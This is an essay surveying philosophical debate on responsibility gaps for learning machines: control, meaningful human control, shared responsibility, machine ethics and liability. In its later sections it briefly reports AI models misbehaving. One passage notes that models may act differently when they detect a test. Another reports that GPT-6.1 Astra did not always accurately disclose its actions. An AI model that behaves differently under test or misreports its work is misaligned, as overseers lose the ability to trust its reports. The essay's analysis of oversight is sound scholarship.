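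Simpson and Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), call this the "responsibility trilemma". Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death, which he considers the least that people owe their enemies. He allows for accidents, but not for a weapon that typically leaves nobody to hold responsible. Having a person approve every attack would solve the problem for a while, but he expects militaries to abandon this as battles get faster and enemies attack the radio links. Sparrow therefore applies the restrictive reading of the control claim to weapons, rejecting the machines to preserve the existing practice of holding people responsible. Matthias would change that practice so that the machines could still be used.

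Matthias's argument requires only that people cannot predict what the machine will do, while Sparrow's argument about the commanding officer also requires that the machine make a choice of its own. Sparrow accepts that if a weapon is merely unpredictable, it may be similar enough to artillery that the officer is responsible. This is a good reply to Matthias, since the Mars vehicle and the elevators are unpredictable but hardly make choices the way a grown-up child does.

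### A robot that learns to make people move

Suppose a university buys delivery robots that keep learning after the sale. Their maker has set them to prefer short trips and avoid collisions. After three months, one robot has learned that pedestrians step aside if it rolls toward them without slowing down, although nobody wrote a rule telling it to make people move. For weeks this behavior saves time and nobody gets hurt. Then the robot rolls toward a student who is looking at her phone and breaks her ankle.

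The maker could not have predicted what this robot would do to this student. But its engineers chose to count short trips as success, and they could have asked what a robot might do to shorten a trip through a crowd. They also had more control than the argument implies. They could have programmed a minimum distance from pedestrians that no learning could change. Or the company could have collected the robots' data, trained a new version on it, and tested that version before installing it. The premise about the maker is therefore true of the particular movement but doubtful for the risk.

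Matthias argues in a footnote that statistical knowledge does not help to settle who is responsible. Even if 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, he writes, a given elevator may still make errors. This seems to dismiss statistical knowledge too quickly. Suppose a company has 10,000 robots, each makes 20 trips a day, and one trip in a million injures someone. The company should expect an injury every five days, and the chance of a month without one is only about 1 in 400. Although it cannot know who will get hurt, it can't claim to be surprised when somebody does. A bus company can make similar forecasts about its drivers, so foreseeing injuries does not by itself make a company blameworthy. But a company that foresees them has to justify running the robots at all.

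At the start of the three months, the university knows only what the maker has told it. If students then complain for weeks that the robot pushes through crowds, the university knows about the danger and can stop using the robot. Noticing this danger takes no expertise, but Matthias is right that some operators can't tell when their machine is wrong. His example is a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. Nobody there can check its diagnoses, and if somebody could, the area would not need the machine.

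The robot itself is an easy case on Sparrow's view. The university could destroy it, but nobody would think this had punished it.

### Responsibility for an earlier decision

The remaining premise is that responsibility requires control. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, rejects it. The chapter describes a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She has no control over the car at that moment, but she knew she might have a seizure, weighed the risk, and decided to drive, which is enough to make her responsible. Similarly, the owner of a self-driving car does not know when or where it will hit someone, but knows, or ought to know, that cars can hit people.

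The example refutes the idea that a person must have control at the moment of the accident to be responsible. But the driver did control whether she got into the car, so the example is compatible with a weaker premise, that she must at some point have controlled whether to take the risk. The people who release an unpredictable robot usually have that much control, since nobody forces them to release it. In another footnote, Matthias grants that the manufacturer of a learning elevator might be responsible for selling it without adequate warnings. He sets this aside as "a different point", but it is probably the main point for the injured student.

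Foreseeing the kind of harm is still not enough for blame. If the driver had gone ten years without a seizure and her doctor had told her it was safe to drive, few people would blame her, though she knew about the risk. The chapter partly allows for this, because it treats a responsible person as a candidate for punishment who may not deserve any. It is less convincing when it treats the user as the most obvious culprit, because the university knows much less than the maker about how the robots learn, and the customer waiting for her lunch knows even less.

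The chapter also concedes that there may be a responsibility gap when nobody could have foreseen the consequences. It therefore disagrees with Matthias mainly about how often gaps occur, which depends on how much people can foresee.

### Deciding who has to answer

In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014, in print 2015), Johnson develops the view she shared with Noorman that any responsibility gap would result from human choices. People would have to decide to release machines that nobody can understand or control, and separately decide to accept that nobody answers for what these machines do. The university could use learning robots and still insist that somebody answer for each injury.

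She thinks that Matthias and Sparrow overlook how much funders, regulators, manufacturers and the public influence what engineers build. As evidence, she cites a 2012 report for the US Department of Defense, which suggested a shift from autonomous robots to robots that support human decisions. The report is weak evidence about the direction of development, because companies have since put AI agents to work with very little supervision. But executives chose to do that, which fits her more general claim.

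Johnson uses "responsibility" here to mean accountability, or having to answer for what happened. The university could require the maker to investigate every injury, including those nobody could have predicted, and publish the results.

This arrangement would be worth having, but it does not answer Matthias's worry about fairness. A gap in accountability is avoidable, as Johnson argues, since people can choose who has to explain an accident. But they cannot choose who deserves blame for it, so there may still be a gap in blame.

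In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) agrees with her that the gap depends on human choices, but he focuses more on how people direct their existing practices of holding one another responsible. He thinks these practices are varied enough to deal with the "alleged gap", and called a follow-up paper *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. He would extend some of these practices to machines, though he admits that this falls short of the responsibility people have. For example, the maker could penalize the robot in training whenever it rolls toward someone, until it stops doing so. That would protect the next student, but the student whose ankle was broken would be right to feel that nobody had answered to her for her injury.

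The handbook chapter suggests that even a real gap need not be a moral tragedy. Engineers can repair a machine without anyone being to blame, and people can honor a victim in other ways, such as a funeral. But someone needs a motive to make the repair, and the prospect of blame is one. Sparrow also thinks a dead soldier's relatives are entitled to know why he died and who is responsible, and they do not learn this from a funeral.

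### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people have been using the term "responsibility gap" for several different problems. The table lists the four kinds of responsibility they distinguish, with each applied to the campus robots.

| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | How the robots might leave a gap |
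|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for wrongdoing | Neither the maker nor the university could reasonably have foreseen the injury |
| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons and actions to others | The engineers cannot tell the student why the robot did not slow down |
| Public accountability | Public officials explaining their actions to a public forum | The city licenses the robots using a private company's risk scores, which officials cannot examine |
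| Active responsibility | Promoting shared goals and preventing harm | Managers care about delivery times and assume that safety is someone else's job |

Matthias's argument concerns only culpability, and Johnson's reply mostly concerns accountability, so both can seem right. The four gaps also have different causes. The city's gap comes from secrecy and outsourcing and would remain if the robots stopped learning. Even culpability gaps are older than learning machines, since large organizations create them through the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore think a remedy for one gap may leave the others open. For instance, a readable log of the robot's decisions would help the engineers explain the accident, but it would not make the managers care about pedestrians.

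They classify Matthias and Sparrow as "fatalists", who see the gap as a new and intractable problem. The label does not suit Sparrow well, because he thinks people can avoid the gap by not deploying the weapons. It is also odd to call a failure of active responsibility a gap. If the managers ignore a duty to protect pedestrians, they are responsible. Their ignorance might excuse them, but only if it was not their own fault.

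### Harm that no one's fault explains

Tracing responsibility back to the decision to release a machine does not always show that somebody is responsible for the harm. Suppose the maker of the campus robots recklessly skipped the brake tests, but the brakes work perfectly. The student breaks her ankle because the robot has learned to roll toward people, which the brake tests would not have revealed. The maker deserves blame for skipping the tests, but its recklessness does not explain her injury, and it would deserve the same blame if the robot had never hurt anyone.

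This may be why Sparrow and the handbook chapter draw opposite lessons from child soldiers. The chapter holds an officer responsible if he arms a child who then kills civilians. Sparrow thinks children act too independently for their officers to control them, and understand too little to be responsible themselves, so nobody is responsible for the deaths. The officer is certainly to blame for sending a child into battle. Whether he is also to blame for the deaths depends on whether they are the kind of harm that made it wrong to send the child, and they surely are. The same would be true of the robots' maker if it had ignored reports that the robots were learning to push people.

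A maker can also do everything right and still cause harm. Simpson and Müller accept this, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain. Bridges sometimes collapse even though the engineers took every reasonable precaution, and society tolerates this. Simpson and Müller think society can also tolerate learning machines if the machines reduce the overall risk, minimize the risk to each person, and fail as rarely as is technically feasible.

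Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to assuming what is in dispute, because nobody has settled what reasonable care means for such machines. A learning robot can change after a test, so the test can't show how it will behave next year, as a load test on a bridge roughly can. A useful standard would probably have to limit how much the robot may change between tests.

Matthias was untroubled when a human technician lost the Mars vehicle through no fault of his own, so counting a learning machine's blameless accident as a responsibility gap needs some explanation. One difference is that he expects such accidents to become more common as learning machines spread. Another is that they look like wrongdoing. The student would be right to resent a person who pushed through crowds to save time, and when a robot does it, she may look for someone else to resent. Santoni de Sio and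 Mecacci cite the philosopher John Danaher's worry that this desire produces scapegoats, such as the operators in Elish's moral crumple zone.

The size of the responsibility gap depends on how often learning machines do harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Each case makes the next one easier to foresee, provided somebody investigates it and publishes the results. Once one robot is known to have learned to push people, other makers cannot plead ignorance. But a machine that can learn many kinds of behavior can also do harm in many new ways, and nobody may be to blame the first time each one occurs.

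### Vouching for what a machine reports

*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) extends Sparrow's argument from what machines do to what they report. It starts from the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that making an assertion is a kind of action. Someone who asserts that a path is clear commits herself to defending the claim and to acting on it, and others can criticize her if it is false. If machines cannot be responsible for their actions, they cannot make such commitments. A person therefore has to vouch for what a machine reports. There is a *testimony gap* when nobody can fairly be expected to do so, for instance because nobody can check the report.

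Brandom describes a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red" when it sees something red. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, as she could from a measuring instrument, but the parrot has not made a claim that it could defend.

Suppose the campus robot's log records that the student stepped into its path, and the maker cites this to deny fault. If the log is wrong, nobody has lied. Before the university accepts it as evidence, someone should vouch for it, perhaps an engineer who has compared hundreds of logs with video recordings. Sparrow and Flenady do not require her to explain how the robot produces its logs. It may be enough that she has found them reliable over time and that her peers trust her judgment, which is much less than full control.

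The testimony gap also arises with machines that only give advice. Sparrow had already described fighter pilots who rely on a computer to label other aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but he has no time to check the information he is given. Leaving the final decision to a person therefore does not ensure that anyone can fairly be held responsible for it.

Sparrow and Flenady go too far, however, in claiming that a machine's output is worthless as evidence unless somebody vouches for it. A hiker who finds an old thermometer and checks it in ice and in boiling water has good reason to believe its readings. They could answer that she is now vouching for it herself, but she believes the readings because she checked the thermometer, not because she is willing to take the blame if it is wrong. A manager who signs for a robot's log without any way of checking it takes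 the blame for errors but adds no evidence that the log is accurate, and Sparrow and Flenady would not accept her signature either.

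## What critics propose in place of full control

Several critics of the control claim propose a relationship between people and artifact that is weaker than full control but still leaves somebody answerable. An engineer is in a similar position after comparing hundreds of a robot's logs with video recordings, able to vouch for the next log but not to predict what it will contain. The critics disagree about what the relationship should be. Two philosophers at Delft University of Technology have redefined control so that nobody has to steer the machine. Dodig Crnkovic and her co-authors want people and machines to share responsibility. Machine ethicists would build ethical limits or ethical reasoning into the artifact so that it behaves acceptably even when nobody is watching it.

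### Meaningful human control

The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2015 the campaign group Article 36 stated the principle that humans, not computers, should ultimately remain in control of decisions about lethal military operations, and so remain morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars liked it, but nobody had said exactly what made control meaningful, so engineers could not design for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

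Critics first explain why having a person present is not enough. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on is part of the procedure, but he has neither the information nor the options to influence it. Another soldier may have influence, but only over a minor part of the system, or she may badly misjudge what the machine can do.

Their definition adapts a theory of ordinary human action by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, a person has *guidance control* over an action if the mechanism behind her decision responds to reasons and is her own. A man with agoraphobia may see a strong reason to help an injured neighbor outside, yet be unable to leave the house. His mechanism does not respond to that reason, so he is not to blame. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but they are the reasons of the people who brainwashed him. By contrast,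 a woman who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows she is relying on a random device, and she can't blame the coin for the result.

Fischer and Ravizza's theory is compatibilist, so it does not require the freedom from prior causes that Johnson and the defenders of artificial moral agents argued about. This makes it easier to extend to machines, because if responsibility does not depend on a special human power at the moment of action, people can remain responsible for a decision they hand to a machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, and they adapt the theory's two conditions to it.

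*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain this with the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, which concerns what would happen if the facts were different. The car would register a child in the road if, and only if, one were there. It would also act differently if the people behind it had good reason to want it to.

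A good record does not establish any of this. In one of their examples, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies, but only by detecting snow, which most of the wolf pictures contained. If 98% of the wolf pictures in a test show snow and only 2% of the husky pictures do, the program will be right 98% of the time but wrong about every husky in the snow. A car that had learned to recognize pedestrians by the stripes of a crosswalk could have an equally good record until someone crossed the street elsewhere.

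Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that how closely a system must track human reasons depends on the setting, and they do not demand perfect tracking. A robot in a hospital should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. They leave open which people's reasons the system has to track. A car that keeps to the speed limit when its passenger is late for a meeting still tracks the legislature's reasons, though not hers. In their view, an automated car should follow all the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, but perhaps not an individual driver's interpretation of them.

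*Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may fairly hold her responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon because nobody has trained them properly. No one meets both requirements, so there is a responsibility gap even if everyone acts in good faith. Tracing should help to prevent accidents as well as explain them, since a person who knows about a weakness and knows that she will answer for it has a reason to address it.

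### An automated car with and without a driver

A driverless shuttle can be under meaningful human control even if it has no steering wheel. For example, a shuttle might run between a train station and a hospital in a lane closed to pedestrians and cyclists. It brakes for any object ahead, gives way to ambulances, and stays in the depot when it snows, because its maker knows that snow interferes with its sensors. A safety manager understands these limits, can stop the service, and knows that she will have to answer for an accident. The closed lane is part of this control, because the shuttle would be dangerous among pedestrians. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count such a restriction as a legitimate way of achieving control, because it removes the situations that the vehicle cannot handle.

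The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg had someone in the driver's seat and still failed the tracking condition. Everyone involved had reason to want the car to brake for a person crossing the road, but its software did not account for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

It is less clear whether the car met the tracing condition. Uber's designers knew they were relying on the operator during the one-second delay. The operators knew that people often crossed the road outside crosswalks. The condition requires that at least one person understood both facts, saw how they combined, and accepted responsibility for the result. A company can check this before a test drive. If there is no such person, putting another person in the car will not help unless somebody first explains to that person what the car will fail to do.

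An expert quoted in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* makes the same point about robots that work with firefighters. The expert considers control meaningful if the operator, the robot's designer, or both can influence the situation in the right way.

### Objections to the definition

People can do terrible things with a machine that is under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war but uses it anyway to gain a military advantage. The weapon's behavior tracks her reasons, though they are bad, and she is plainly responsible for the attack. They accept this result because they present control as necessary but not sufficient for acceptable behavior.

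It is harder to say which reasons are "relevant". Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, objects that the tracking condition conflicts with agent-neutral moral theories, on which moral reasons do not belong to particular people. A utilitarian, for example, thinks that everybody has the same reason to prevent a pedestrian's death, so it would make little sense to ask whether the car responds to the engineer's reason or the passenger's. The objection matters less to someone designing a shuttle, because the engineer, the passenger and the city will agree about most of what it should do. But they may disagree if a bleeding passenger wants the shuttle to break the speed limit, and the definition does not specify whose reasons the shuttle should then follow.

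The main difficulty is finding out whether a system meets the conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want it to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to human reasons. For the shuttle, engineers can come close to showing this by testing the brakes and fencing off the lane. For an AI model that works on a computer for hours, they would have to show how it would respond in countless situations that nobody has listed. Testing is again limited, because rare failures take impractically long to find and the model may behave differently when it detects a test. Tracing is also harder, because people can understand such a model's capabilities only as far as their tests reveal them. These difficulties don't refute the definition, but they suggest that some AI agents already in use are not under meaningful human control, and that the standard is more demanding than its critics and some of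 its supporters assume.

### Letting operators contest a decision

An airline pilot relies on a collision avoidance system that can swerve faster than he can. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that he has a duty to check beforehand, or have someone check for him, whether the system will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he skips the check and the system later stops him from doing it, he may be responsible for the collision. But he cannot inspect everything himself, and if the fault lay with an engineer or a mechanic on whom he reasonably relied, the responsibility traces back to them. Designers therefore have a duty not to make the pilot's check impossible or unduly difficult.

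Another proposal is for designers to give people the means to contest a system's decisions. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* draws on the *contestable AI by design* framework, which lists five features: built-in safeguards against harm, interactive control over automated decisions, explanations of the system's behavior, a way to request human review, and tools that let affected people or third parties examine the system. The framework also recommends practices for developers, such as continuing to check quality after deployment and accepting outside oversight.

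Suppose a remote operator notices that delivery robots cross a road just before a blind bend. With an override, she can stop each robot at the crossing, but the software will keep sending robots there. If she can contest the decision, she can see that the software chose this crossing because it saves 90 seconds, and she can suspend the crossing for all the robots. A named engineer must then either remove it from the map or explain to her why it is safe. Contesting the decision gives her a say in the rule, which an override does not, but she still needs the override because contesting is far too slow to stop a robot already in the road.

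Explanations alone would not be enough. According to *Let Me Take Over*, someone who contests a decision needs to know whether it was permissible as well as correct, and permissibility can depend on facts outside the system. For example, a university may have promised the city that it would keep its robots off a particular road, and an explanation of how the software compares routes would not reveal that promise.

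*Human control of AI systems* raises a practical objection about *foundation models*, large models that companies adapt to many tasks. The more such a model can do, the harder it is to design a display that shows an operator its state and uncertainty without overwhelming her. A route planner can show her that a route saves 90 seconds, but when a model reads 400 documents before sending an email, she can't easily tell whether the reason it gives for the email had anything to do with the computation that produced it.

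If operators lack the means to contest a system's decisions, their formal authority can work against them. *Who is controlling whom?*, which deals with AI in security decisions, warns that people who keep the power to decide may become "moral scapegoats" for the machine's mistakes, much like the operators in Elish's moral crumple zone. It considers reversing the usual arrangement, so that a person acts and the AI system checks her. In a hospital, a nurse would set the dose on a drug pump and the software would flag a dose ten times the normal one. The nurse would stay in practice and the software would do the tedious monitoring, so each would have a more suitable task. But this arrangement works only where a person can do the task fast enough, and companies often buy AI systems for tasks that people do too slowly.

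### Sharing responsibility with machines

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave all moral responsibility with people. In *Sharing moral responsibility with robots*, Dodig-Crnkovic and Persson (2008) instead regard responsibility as a social mechanism for regulating behavior. In their view, if a system handles a task intelligently, learns from experience and makes its own decisions, people have reason to call it responsible for that task. They think this can count as moral responsibility if the task has moral consequences.

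Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü develop the idea by drawing on the philosophers Daniel Dennett and P. F. Strawson. As they read them, both philosophers treat responsibility as a role that a group's norms define. On the classical view, a machine must have the right mental states before anyone can hold it responsible. Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü find this impractical, since engineers cannot settle questions about free will before they build a robot. They add that people cannot observe each other's intentions directly either, and infer them from behavior.

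A hospital might give a supply robot the task of keeping the corridors clear in an emergency. A robot that merely stops when it bumps into something has hardly any functional responsibility for this task. Another robot might recognize the alarm, move into a doorway, check whether a bed could get past, and send a warning if it couldn't. This robot can hold more responsibility because it can assess the outcome of its actions. Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü think the degree of responsibility should depend on how intelligent and autonomous the machine is and what people use it for. A program that buys and sells cars needs only the ethics of its trade, such as not cheating its user to benefit someone else.

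*Responsibility and Robot Ethics* (2019) gives a reason for treating responsibility as a matter of degree. A responsible agent needs to be able to communicate, act autonomously and judge, and these abilities all come in degrees. But the article also defines being responsible as being answerable. The supply robot can report that it blocked a bed, but it cannot explain itself to the patient's family or accept that it was wrong. A two-year-old who can talk a little is not slightly responsible for a car accident, and the robot may likewise have too little of these abilities to be responsible at all.

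### High reliability organizations

Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü take their practical model from *high reliability organizations*, such as those in aviation, health care and the nuclear industry, which do complex and dangerous work but remain safe and effective. These organizations expect errors and try to learn from them. Staff report mistakes openly and are not punished unless they behaved egregiously. Investigators ask what went wrong before asking who did it.

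Suppose the supply robot leaves too little room for a bed, and a nurse has to drag it out of the way. If she expects blame for having left it there, she may say nothing. In a high reliability organization, she reports it. An engineer finds that a new handrail has made the corridor 20 centimeters narrower than on the robot's map. He corrects the map, checks the other corridors for handrails, and warns other hospitals that use the robot. Nobody had to predict what the robot would do or decide whether it deserved blame. Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü take a similar view of punishing machines, arguing that the problem is solved if reprogramming the robot makes the system safe.

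Dodig-Crnkovic and Persson think a producer still has to ensure before the sale that the machine functions properly in reasonably foreseeable circumstances. Since nobody can test it in every situation, there must also be measures to limit the damage when something unforeseen happens.

The comparison works best where people notice small errors before large ones happen. Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü acknowledge in a footnote that the Fukushima disaster shows how dangerous an industry can be even if it is very reliable under normal conditions. Learning from experience also requires honest reports. Investigators can't assume that a machine's account of its own mistakes is complete, even though a robot, unlike an anxious nurse, has no fear of punishment that would lead it to hide them. OpenAI's tests found that GPT-6.1 Astra did not always accurately disclose what it had done.

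### Will people blame the machine?

Many people worry that if machines can be responsible, engineers will hand over all responsibility and blame the machine for whatever goes wrong. Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü mention this concern and insist that an artifact's responsibility never reduces the responsibility of its makers. The preprint *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein, 2024) divides the work more explicitly. People design, oversee and update a system's ethical features, and the system carries out its tasks within them. The people who create, deploy and regulate the system keep ultimate responsibility for the whole.

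Ordinary delegation suggests that they are right. A ward manager who asks an orderly to keep the corridors clear still answers for choosing him, training him and checking his work. If the orderly neglects the task, he answers for that himself. If she gives the task to a robot instead, she keeps the same duties, but nobody can demand an explanation or an apology from the robot. So delegating to a machine should leave people with more to answer for than delegating to a competent adult does. The hospital could record, next to each task it gives to a robot, who decided that the robot was fit for it, so that people would know whom to question if they were told that the robot was responsible.

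Such a record resolves the worry in principle, although people may still blame the robot in practice. But it is unclear what the word "responsible" adds. If the robot's share of responsibility never reduces anyone else's, the hospital could call keeping the corridors clear the robot's *function* without losing anything useful, and this would remove the temptation to blame the robot. Johnson could accept nearly every practical recommendation that Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü make and reject only their vocabulary.

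Treating responsibility purely as a means of regulation has a deeper problem. Suppose that after an accident nobody could have foreseen, the hospital publicly blames an innocent engineer, and engineers elsewhere start testing their robots more carefully. If the purpose of responsibility is to improve future behavior, it is hard to explain what the hospital did wrong. Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü could reply that scapegoating makes people hide their errors and so makes hospitals more dangerous. That is probably true in general, but the engineer's objection is that she did nothing to deserve the blame, and it would be just as good even if blaming her made hospitals safer.

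Besides a safer corridor, the patient may want someone to be held responsible. Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü recognize that some people see punishment as compensation for harm, but reply that modern work involves so many people that it is generally impossible to blame one of them. This is a poor reason to stop looking, since several people can share the blame. High reliability organizations still blame people for egregious behavior, so they evidently think they can learn from an accident and also blame someone for it.

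### Building ethics into the artifact

Reports and reviews take days, but a trading program can make thousands of decisions in a second. Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein repeat Gianfranco Basti's contrast between the slow responsibility of conscious humans and the fast responsiveness of machines. If a machine has to act before anyone can intervene, any ethical limits must already be built into it. This is one of the main arguments for machine ethics.

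In 2008 the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek complained, in a passage that Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü quote, that engineering ethics concentrates on designers' decisions and "remains too external to the moral significance of technologies themselves." For example, once the campus robots have learned to roll toward people, students start stepping off the path to let them by. The robots have then changed who gives way to whom, which an inquiry into whether some engineer was careless could miss.

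His complaint is fair to ethics that only looks for a negligent individual, but less fair to Johnson, who calls artifacts moral entities and wants people to evaluate the landmine as well as the soldiers. An artifact's moral significance also does not imply that it should contain ethical reasoning. A speed bump protects children by slowing cars down, and ethical reasoning would not make it more effective.

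To separate these possibilities, Moor (2006) distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*. The table applies them to delivery robots.

| Kind of agent | What makes it one | How a delivery robot might qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical-impact agent | Its use has ethical consequences | It brings meals to people who can't leave home, and takes work from couriers |
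| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built in constraints that keep it safe and reliable | It cannot go faster than walking pace |
| Explicit ethical agent | It represents ethical principles and reasons about them | While carrying urgent medicine, it weighs the delay against the risk of crossing a crowded square |
| Full ethical agent | It has consciousness and free will | It regrets knocking someone down |

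Moor's examples of implicit ethical agents are cash machines and autopilots, and the Therac-20 would also qualify because of its interlocks. He left open the debate over whether full ethical agents are possible, but thought people should try to develop explicit ones because machines would increasingly have to act where human intervention was limited. The serious obstacles he saw were the lack of a unified ethical theory to program, the limits of machine learning, and machines' lack of the common sense needed to recognize what would count as harm.

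Engineers give up some control when they move from implicit to explicit agents. An engineer who sets a robot's top speed in ordinary code knows that the robot will not exceed it. If she gives the robot principles to weigh, it can handle situations she did not foresee, but she no longer knows what it will decide in them.

The 2024 preprint describes Basti and Giuseppe Vitiello's proposal for recovering some of that control. Training first builds ethical constraints into what the machine optimizes. For example, a trading program looks for the most profitable investment among those whose money comes from and goes to acceptable places. A separate program, the *ethical reasoner*, then checks each decision against explicit rules before the machine acts on it. The reasoner uses deontic logic, a formal logic of obligation and permission, so people can follow its reasoning even if they cannot follow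 the trading program's.

But the reasoner can only judge the description it receives. If the trading program wrongly classifies a front for money laundering as a bakery, the reasoner will judge the investment permissible, as it would be for a real bakery. The preprint also suggests using additional AI systems to monitor the first one in real time. This helps only to the extent that the systems do not make the same mistakes, as with programs written by separate teams.

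### Do machines need to reason morally?

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins (2019) examine the usual arguments for giving robots moral reasoning. Supporters claim that such robots would prevent harm, earn the public's trust, refuse immoral uses, reason better than people do, and teach people about morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins find none of these reasons good enough. They place the burden of proof on machine ethicists and argue that commercial development of these robots should stop until that burden is met.

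The critics are most persuasive about preventing harm. Engineers have made lawnmowers, elevators and microwave ovens safer without programming them to make moral judgments. A delivery robot that stops whenever its rangefinder detects an obstacle protects a child at least as well as one that reasons about the child's interests, and engineers can test it much more thoroughly. In Moor's terms, many of the machines people want to make ethical need only be implicit ethical agents.

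This claim is harder to defend for a general-purpose AI model. A rangefinder cannot detect that an email would humiliate its recipient, or that a user asking about poisons is frightened for her child. A developer could avoid such judgments by making the model refuse every sensitive request, but that is also an ethical choice, and often a bad one. When people use a model for almost anything, some values will shape its answers, whether or not anyone has written them down.

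In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution setting out the principles it wants its AI model Claude to follow, which it also uses in training. The document mainly explains the company's reasons, in the hope that Claude will judge well where no rule applies, but it also absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping anyone make biological weapons. Claude is therefore closer to Moor's explicit agents than to his cash machines. But engineers cannot inspect these principles as rules inside the model, as they could in Basti and Vitiello's reasoner. Training has to turn the document into behavior, and may do so imperfectly.

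In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model, for the present, to give a very high priority to not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI systems, generally above its other ethical values, because training might have given it mistaken values without anyone noticing. Claude may disagree with an instruction or decline to take part in something it judges wrong, but it should not use deception or sabotage to resist correction. Wiener thought complete subservience and complete intelligence were incompatible. Anthropic, which asks for neither, tries to leave the model room to judge its tasks while reserving for people the decision to stop or retrain it.

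Claude has to learn this priority in the same way as everything else, so a flaw in its training that gave it bad values could also weaken its willingness to accept correction. Outsiders can read in the document what Anthropic was aiming for, criticize that aim and compare it with what the model does. The document is not evidence that Anthropic has succeeded, so the company still needs tests, monitoring and limits on what the model can access.

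### What engineers still control

Suppose an automated car brakes hard for a plastic bag on a highway, and a motorcyclist hits it from behind. The three proposals differ on where the engineers' control lies.

| Proposal | What the engineers control | What they answer for | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Where the car may drive, which reasons it responds to, and who understands its limits | Releasing the car when nobody understood how it treats harmless objects | Situations in which the car tracks the wrong feature |
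| Shared responsibility | Which tasks the car has, and how reports of needless braking reach someone who can act | Giving the car a task it was unfit for, or ignoring earlier reports | The first accident of its kind |
| Machine ethics | The principles they build in, and the training and tests | Choosing those principles, and trusting the car to apply them | How the car weighs a possible child ahead against the motorcyclist behind |

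Engineers still bear some responsibility in all of these cases, even though no one controls the moment of braking. Even Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü, who would assign the car some functional responsibility, do not reduce the engineers' responsibility in return. Engineers who tested the car carefully and had no reports of needless braking may still be blameless.

The proposals also take effect at different times. The tracing condition applies before release, and it is the only one that directly requires a company to keep a car off the road if no one understands it well enough. Built-in values operate during the drive, when no person can react in time. Sharing responsibility the way high reliability organizations do mostly helps afterwards, by making sure the next car treats a plastic bag differently. A company that relied only on built-in values would have nobody who knew when those values were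 likely to fail, and no reliable way to hear from the motorcyclists who had managed to stop in time.

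## Legal liability without full control

Even if nobody deserves blame for an accident, somebody has to bear its cost. In the earlier example, the university's delivery robot learned to roll toward pedestrians and broke a student's ankle. Suppose her treatment and lost wages come to €20,000. Unless the law lets her recover the money from someone, she bears the loss herself, even though she never chose to use the robot.

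### Fault and strict liability

Under *fault liability*, the student must prove that someone was careless. She might show that the maker skipped a test that competent makers run, or that the university ignored weeks of complaints. If everyone took reasonable care, she receives no compensation.

Under *strict liability* for products, a person injured by a delivery robot has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. The public can reasonably expect a delivery robot not to drive into someone who is looking at her phone, so a robot that does may be defective however well its engineers tested it. The maker may then have to pay for an injury that it did not foresee and could have prevented only by not selling the robot.

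The usual justification for strict liability is that the maker profits from the robots and can spread the cost of injuries. If one trip in a million causes a €20,000 injury, injuries cost an average of 2 cents per trip. The maker can add that to the price of a delivery or buy insurance. The student cannot share her loss with the people whose deliveries went well. But strict liability does not make the maker pay for every accident. A cyclist who rides into a robot parked in plain sight would probably lose a claim against the maker, because nothing is wrong with the robot.

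Ordinary liability rules can also make a company pay for what its software does. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument, held the airline liable for everything on its website, and awarded Moffatt C$812. Moffatt could easily prove his case because he could point to the chatbot's answer and to what it had cost him. It would be much harder to prove what went wrong inside a robot that had been learning for months.

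### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

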